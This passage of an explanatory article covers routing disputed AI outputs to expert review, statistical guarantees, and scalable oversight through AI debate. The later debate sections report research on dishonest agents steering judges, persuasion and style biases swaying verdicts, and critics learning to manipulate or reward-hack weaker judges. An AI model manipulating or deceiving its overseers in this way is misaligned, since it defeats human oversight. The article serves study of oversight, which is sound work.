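The total is 998 errors, or 10%, which matches the true rate. The unweighted estimate from the 800 reviewed items would be 226/800, or 28%.

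This split removes the bias, but it isn't the most precise use of 800 reviews. The estimate is about as precise as one from 650 random reviews without predictions, according to Zrnic and Candès's variance formula. Most of the first model's errors are among the unanimous items, where each of the 400 reviews represents 23 items.

Zrnic and Candès prove that the best probability of reviewing an item is proportional to the typical size of the prediction's error, √E[(Y − f(X))² | X]. Once the team has corrected its prediction for unanimous items to 6.5%, the typical error is 0.5 for disputed items and about 0.25 for unanimous ones. The best plan for estimating the error rate therefore uses about 120 of the 800 reviews on disputed items and 680 on unanimous ones. Its estimate is as precise as one from about 1,000 random reviews without predictions. Choosing the 800 items at random and using the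 same predictions would match about 930, so targeting adds little here.

The same plan would correct only about 104 answers, compared with 400 if all 800 reviews went to disputed answers, so no single allocation is best for both purposes.

If the review probability is proportional to the committee's disagreement, a unanimous item has no chance of review, and no weight can correct for that. Zrnic and Candès recommend mixing the targeted probabilities with a uniform one, which in effect adds a random audit. With 800 reviews for 10,000 items, an even mix gives every item at least a 4% chance of review, so no weight exceeds 25. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) gives an example in which targeted sampling did worse than uniform sampling because some probabilities were extreme, and proposes a version that guards against this.

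In tests on opinion surveys, census data and protein research, Zrnic and Candès report that their method can save over 80% of the labels that classical estimates require. Classical estimates don't use model predictions, so the saving reflects both the use of predictions and the careful choice of which items to label.

### Choosing items by a model's stated confidence

The probabilities can also be based on a single model's confidence, without a committee. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-4o to label texts and estimate how likely each label was to be right. As human labels came in, they trained a second model to predict the size of GPT-4o's errors from these estimates, and used the predictions to set the probability of asking a person.

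The estimator for an average multiplies GPT-4o's labels by a factor λ between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the estimate's error. If GPT-4o's labels are useless, λ is 0 and the estimate uses only the human labels.

They tested the method on five quantities, each with a budget of 500 human labels. A gain of 30% in the table means that the method's estimate with 500 human labels was as precise as an estimate from 650 human labels alone. The last column shows how often a 90% confidence interval based only on GPT-4o's labels contained the value calculated from all the human labels.

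| Quantity estimated | Gain, targeted labels | Gain, random labels | GPT-4o alone, intervals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" and "us" on politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Link between wording and stance on global warming | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning news | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning news | 64% | 61% | 90% |

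GPT-4o's labels agreed with people's better on global warming than on the other tasks, yet GPT-4o alone got even the direction of the link wrong there. So a model's labels can agree well with people's on average and still give wrong results in some calculations.

The difference between the two gain columns overstates the value of targeting, because the random version lacked both targeting and the adjustable λ. On right-leaning news, the two versions were almost equal. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that if stated confidence is a poor guide to error, targeted sampling can do worse than random sampling, even with λ.

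### A guarantee for the answers that nobody reviews

A team may care more about errors in the answers it accepts without review than about the overall error rate. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method that guarantees a minimum rate of agreement with human judgments on those answers. The method's models judge which of two texts people would prefer, and pass a comparison on when their confidence is below a threshold.

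To set the threshold, people first label a random calibration set, usually of 500 comparisons. The procedure starts with a very high threshold and counts how often the model disagrees with people on the calibration items above it. From this count, it calculates an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement, allowing a 10% risk that the true rate is higher. It then lowers the threshold step by step, as long as the upper limit stays within the rate the user permits.

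If the user permits 10% disagreement and 200 calibration items lie above the threshold, the model may disagree with people on at most 14 of them. Allowing 20, which is exactly 10%, is too risky because the calibration items may show less disagreement than new items by chance. When Jung and colleagues set GPT-4's threshold without this margin on pairs of summaries, it met a 90% agreement target in only 47.5% of runs.

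To estimate its confidence, the model simulates a kind of committee of annotators. It judges each comparison up to five times, each time after seeing a few examples of human preferences, from a different annotator where possible. Its confidence is the average probability it gives the preferred text, so it falls when the simulated annotators disagree. For GPT-4, this halved the gap between confidence and actual agreement, compared with asking the model how sure it was.

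Each comparison starts with a small model, Mistral-7B, and moves to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 if confidence is too low. The table shows averages over 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Task | Target agreement | Comparisons decided | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot answers | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Chatbot answers | 80% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

GPT-4 by itself agreed with people on about 78% of the chatbot comparisons. The experiment left undecided comparisons without a verdict. At the higher target, a team that sent them to experts would have to pay for judgments on 44% of the summary comparisons and 37% of the chatbot comparisons.

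The guarantee covers accepted answers on average, so a 90% target allows the models to be wrong on every question about one rare disease if they do well enough elsewhere. The guarantee also requires calibration items that resemble the items the models will judge later. However, in tests on answers from unfamiliar chatbots, the procedure still met its targets in more than 90% of runs.

No threshold can separate wrong answers from correct ones with the same confidence score. In the two-model example, agreement is the highest possible score, and 6.5% of unanimous answers are wrong. If the user allows an error rate of only 5%, the procedure will usually reject every threshold and send all 10,000 items to the expert. This is expensive, but safer than accepting the unanimous answers without checking them.

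### When a judge can at most halve the labels

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how many human labels a judge model can save when measuring another model's accuracy. Experts mark a random sample of the evaluated model's answers as right or wrong, and the judge marks a much larger number. The expert marks are then used to correct the judge's bias.

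How much this helps depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's marks and the experts'. With unlimited marks from the judge, each expert label is worth at most

1/(1 − ρ²)

labels used alone. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed 1/2 if the judge marks answers correctly no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly. Each expert label is then worth at most two.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge grades 900 of those 1,000 answers correctly. Much of the judge's value depends on which 100 answers it misgrades, not just on how many.

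| The judge's 100 mistakes | Value of each expert label |
|---|---|
| It rejects 100 correct answers | 1.80 |
| It rejects 50 correct answers and accepts 50 wrong ones | 1.25 |
| It accepts all 100 wrong answers | 1.00 |

In the last case the judge approves everything, so its marks contain no information even though 90% of them are correct. Even in the first case, half of the answers it rejects are correct. In the two-model example, using the second model to judge the first makes each random expert label worth about 1.2 labels, which is near the middle of the range.

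The proof assumes that experts label a random sample, that every mark is either right or wrong, and that the estimate is unbiased. A similar limit holds for judges that give probabilities, at least with the standard method of correcting their bias. The limit is looser for a more accurate judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, each expert label can be worth up to four labels used without the judge.

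In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot conversations, the value mostly stayed below two, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model it judged. It clearly exceeded two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model.

The theorem doesn't limit how many errors an expert can correct by starting with disputed answers, and it doesn't cover training labels or targeted sampling. When Dorner and colleagues divided the items into groups and sampled each group separately, however, the gain at the frontier still rarely exceeded a factor of two. Gligorić and colleagues report larger gains, but these don't contradict the theorem because they targeted their labels and estimated effects on politeness and links between words and opinions, not a model's accuracy. A judge can also be more accurate than the model it evaluates when checking an answer is much easier than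 producing one, as with a proof that a program can verify.

### Review by disagreement in practice

*ReviewMap* (2026) used panels of language models to sort comments from scientific peer reviews into three categories, and compared the results with the most common choice among five people. The panel of open-weight models differed from the most common human choice on 47 of 470 comments. The panel was split on 69 comments, including 30 of those 47.

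Reviewing the split items would therefore have caught 64% of the mismatches with 15% of the work. The same number of random reviews would have caught about seven mismatches. The other 17 were among the 401 unanimous comments, a rate of 4.2%. Auditing about 70 of those comments at random would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch. Some of the mismatches may not be model errors, since all five people agreed on only 75% of the comments.

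Disagreement was a much worse sign of error in a medical study. *From API to Action* had four models from different companies extract data from reports of 67 clinical trials. The models agreed less than half the time on which part of the body a treatment targeted, yet when experts checked the answers, average accuracy was between 93.7% and 98.9%. Most of the disagreement came from different wording for the same thing, or from trials with no target to extract. An expert who reviewed every dispute would have spent most of the time confirming correct answers.

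All four models made the error that most needed human review, on a trial that combined non-invasive brain treatments with invasive deep brain stimulation. Random audits are little help with a single faulty trial, because the chance of finding it equals the share of trials audited. A 95% chance would require auditing 64 of the 67 trials. Sending every trial with more than one type of treatment to an expert would take less work, but someone would have to think of that rule beforehand.

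When models screen papers for a literature review, the number of relevant papers found depends on how the team handles disagreements. Suppose two models each miss 10% of the relevant papers, including 6% that both miss. If a person reads every paper that either model selects, the review loses 6% of the relevant papers. If both models must select a paper, it loses 14%. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) cites large evaluations in which combining models found more of the relevant papers, though how many more depended on the rule for combining them. It also warns that a model can agree closely with human screeners and still miss papers that prove relevant on a full reading.

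In automated grading, evaluators disagree much more often on some tasks than on others. *Evaluation of Small Language Models for Arabic Language Processing* (2026) sent answers to human reviewers when its automatic evaluators disagreed about the score. They disagreed on 38.2% of answers to logical reasoning tasks but only 7.3% of answers to closed questions. The most common disputes involved checking mathematics or logic, and a reviewer who can do the calculation can settle these. In such cases, an evaluator sometimes rewarded a wrong answer or marked down a right one.

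A team can count its disputed answers before paying for any labels, so the expert's workload is easy to predict. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) uses disagreements between two model configurations as a queue for checking medical and legal claims. It doesn't treat agreement as proof of accuracy.

Before paying to run a second model on everything, a team should check whether the first model's least confident answers include as many of its errors as the disputed answers do. A random sample with expert labels is enough for this. In the two-model example, 500 random items would include about 40 disputes, which contain 20 of the first model's errors. The team can compare these with the 40 items on which the first model is least confident. If those 40 items contain the same 20 errors, the second model doesn't help choose items for review.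 If they contain 20 different errors, the expert should review both sets.

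## Disputes that experts cannot settle unaided

Expert review of disputed answers is worthwhile only if the expert is right about them more often than the best rule that needs no expert, which is usually to keep the more accurate model's answer. This rule was easy to beat in the earlier examples because the two models were equally accurate and each was right in half of their disputes. It is much harder to beat when one model is clearly better.

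Suppose one model is right on 95% of yes-or-no items and another on 80%, with independent errors. Only the stronger model is right on 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of items, and only the weaker one on 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%. They therefore differ on 23% of items, and the stronger model is right in 19 of every 23 disputes, or about 83%. The table shows what happens to the 2,300 disputes among 10,000 items.

| How the team settles disputes | Disputes settled correctly | Overall accuracy |
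|---|---|---|
| Keep the stronger model's answer | 1,900 | 95.0% |
| Follow an expert who is right 80% of the time | 1,840 | 94.4% |
| Follow an expert who is right 90% of the time | 2,070 | 96.7% |
| Overrule the stronger model only if two 80% experts both do | 2,080 | 96.8% |

The 80% expert reviews 2,300 items and leaves 60 more errors than there would have been without her. In general, if the two models have accuracies a and b, the expert has to be right in more than

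a(1 − b) / [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]

of the disputes. If the stronger model improves to 99%, this break-even point rises to 96%. The expert's accuracy also has to come from disputed items, since people make more mistakes on those than on random ones.

An expert below the break-even point can still help if the team combines her judgement with the models' answers. In the weighted vote described earlier, the stronger model gets a weight of 2.94, and the weaker model and the 80% expert get 1.39 each. The expert and the weaker model together have 2.77, just short of what they need to outvote the stronger model. However, the stronger model is right in 95% of the disputes where she agrees with it and in only 54% of those where she sides with the weaker one. A second expert therefore needs to review only the 700 disputes where the first sided with the weaker model. The two experts do 3,000 reviews in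 all and remove a net 180 errors, provided that their mistakes are independent.

The expert's confidence can help too. If she is right on 95% of the disputes she feels sure about and 65% of an equal number of others, her average is still 80%. Following her only when she is sure raises overall accuracy to 96.4%.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found a set of items on which people beat a model that was better overall. Their AI system used web searches to check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers and was right on 87.7%. Majority votes of crowd workers were right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the system's repeated runs agreed least, the system was right on 60.5% and the crowd on 71.3%. Using the crowd's verdict on just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. (Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best on these same sentences,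 so the gain on new ones would probably be a little smaller.)

### The first line where two calculations differ

An expert who can't judge a whole answer can often judge one line of it. Suppose two models calculate how fast to run a drip for a patient who weighs 154 pounds and needs 5 micrograms of a drug per kilogram per minute. The bag holds 400 milligrams of the drug in 250 millilitres.

| Line | First model | Second model |
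|---|---|---|
| Weight | 154 / 2.2 = 70 kg | 154 / 2.2 = 70 kg |
| Dose per minute | 5 × 70 = 350 micrograms | 5 × 70 = 350 micrograms |
| Dose per hour | 350 × 60 = 21 mg | 350 × 60 = 21 mg |
| Concentration | 400 / 250 = 1.6 mg per ml | 250 / 400 = 0.625 mg per ml |
| Rate | 21 / 1.6 = 13.1 ml per hour | 21 / 0.625 = 33.6 ml per hour |

A reviewer who has never set up a drip may not know whether 13.1 or 33.6 is right. But the calculations first differ on the concentration, which the reviewer can check without knowing anything about the drug. A solution with 400 milligrams in 250 millilitres must contain more than 1 milligram per millilitre, so the second model divided the wrong way round.

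This check covers only the line in dispute. If the prescription was wrong, both models used the same wrong dose, and comparing them won't reveal the error. The second model should also redo its calculation from the corrected line, in case the answers differ again further down.

Some calculations are too long to compare line by line. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose a model claims that there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. It then has to give a wrong count for either the numbers up to 500 or those above, and a second model points out which. They split that half in the same way, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add up the counts and check whether that number is prime. A million numbers would take about 20 rounds, because each round halves the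 range, as in finding a cut-off by bisection.

Irving and colleagues proposed using this idea much more widely, in a method called *debate*. Two AI agents take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them was more truthful and useful. Each agent has a reason to attack the weakest point in the other's case, so the person has to follow only one contested line of a much larger argument. The method relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

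That claim is hardest to defend when the dispute has no short step a person can check. Two models may agree on ten weak signs that a company will go bankrupt and disagree only on how strong the signs are together. Irving and colleagues expect debate to work when the pieces of evidence combine by something as simple as addition, but are unsure about other cases.

Chance causes a similar problem. Suppose a forecast has 20 steps, each with two equally likely outcomes. A dishonest agent can choose the outcome it wants at every step. No single step looks suspicious, but the whole sequence has a probability of about one in a million. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed versions of debate that can handle AI systems with random behaviour and that require far less computation from the honest agent than the original did. But the agents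 still have to reduce the dispute to something the judge can assess.

### Judges who know less than the models

In the early experiments, the judges knew less because the researchers hid information from them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people questions about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. People were right 60% of the time unaided, and 78% when they could question a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. With two models that had read the story and argued for opposite answers, they reached 88%. The models could quote the story, and software confirmed that the quotes were genuine, which gave the judges evidence they could rely on.

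*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate again beat a single adviser, but on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, such as mathematics and logic, it had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Much of the gain in the story experiment may therefore have come from showing people evidence they lacked. An expert who already has the patient's full record would gain less.

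*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test with 507 people in several groups. The participants judged claims about little-known technologies, such as supersonic aircraft, and about half started with a false belief about the topic. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each claim, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

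The improvement is real but small. The percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 correct judges out of 92, so the final accuracy isn't clearly better than a coin toss. It is also far below the 83% needed in the example with two unequal models, although specialists would presumably start from a better position than these participants. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' votes and weighted them by confidence, accuracy after the debate was 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

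People did better in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 study of claims about COVID-19. With debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and AI judges that imitated people of various backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. Debate doesn't always help AI judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

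### What to show the reviewer

A reviewer who trusts a model too much can do worse with its help than without it. But in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues found that people who chatted with an unreliable model did better than the model alone or people without it. Later work shows that the form of the help matters. *Confirmation bias*, a 2025 paper on two studies of human judges, describes how hard it is to help people who know that an AI system is usually but not always right.

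Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help on their uncertain sentences. Unaided crowd workers were right 69.3% of the time. Showing them the search results and relevant quotations raised this to 73.3%. Adding the system's reasoning and verdict helped when the system was right but made people less accurate when it was wrong, so it brought no clear overall gain. A one-round debate didn't help either.

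With the search results and quotations, majority votes raised accuracy on the full set of sentences to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of this gain, because the comparison figure of 89.3% came from an earlier round, before many workers had gained experience. In a later round, AI combined with unaided workers reached 90.3%, and the quotations no longer helped.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when criticism helps an AI judge. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a second agreed or objected, and a weaker model judged the solution. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, where it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own after reading the critic's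 view. A single critique helped about as much as a longer exchange. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the first condition, that the critic be better than the judge, resembles the break-even point for experts.

Style can also sway people when the facts stay the same. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a strong first impression to persuade. These techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. The researchers had kept only debates in which the technique swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary jargon or padding may have less effect.

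Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI systems and human experts in a much larger set of experiments, with 18,978 conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). AI systems changed people's opinions on British policy issues by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, and raised more than three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers. Much of the advantage seems to come from the volume of text that AI systems produce. When limited to human speed and message length, an AI system made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. People barely noticed inaccuracy, with a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of false claims and the feeling that the speaker had made things up.

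These results carry over only partly to checking answers. The listeners were forming opinions on questions with no correct answer, and nobody argued the other side. A reviewer has a narrower question, a rival answer and time to look things up, so she won't necessarily make 4.6 percentage points more mistakes. She is probably just as bad as the listeners at noticing a false claim she doesn't look up.

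In Khan and colleagues' tests with AI judges, more persuasive models made the judge more accurate when two models debated but less accurate when only one advised it. A sensible arrangement is therefore to give both debaters the same small amount of space, limit them to the first step on which they differ, and have software check their quotations.

Training the models on the reviewer's verdicts adds another risk, because the models can learn what persuades her. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate training on mathematics problems reduced this kind of exploitation of a weaker AI judge. But without limits on the agents, the critic could learn to manipulate the judge instead.

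### When nobody can decide yet

A test may settle a dispute even when no one can check any step of the arguments. If two models disagree about whether a program handles leap years, someone can run it with the date 29 February. Other tests are slow or expensive. If one model predicts that a treatment will work for 60% of patients and the other predicts 50%, it takes about 200 patients to tell which is right. Some treatments are too dangerous to try.

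For mathematics and some software, a model can write a formal proof, and a proof checker can verify every step. A person then only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. That can also be difficult, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

When models disagree about a forecast, the team can wait for the outcome. The team should record each model's probability beforehand, because a vague answer is easy to read as correct afterwards. If one model gave an event a 60% chance and the other 70%, a single outcome is little evidence of which model is better, so the team has to compare them over many forecasts. If a decision can't wait, the team can look for an option that would be acceptable whichever model is right.

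The remaining disputes should stay open. Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding an agent for admitting that a question is too hard, but only if it can defend that claim against an opponent. Without that condition, agents could avoid every difficult question. A team can record both answers and why it couldn't choose between them, and leave the item out of the training data. It can also report its error rate as a range. If 50 of 10,000 items remain open, the range is only half a percentage point wide.
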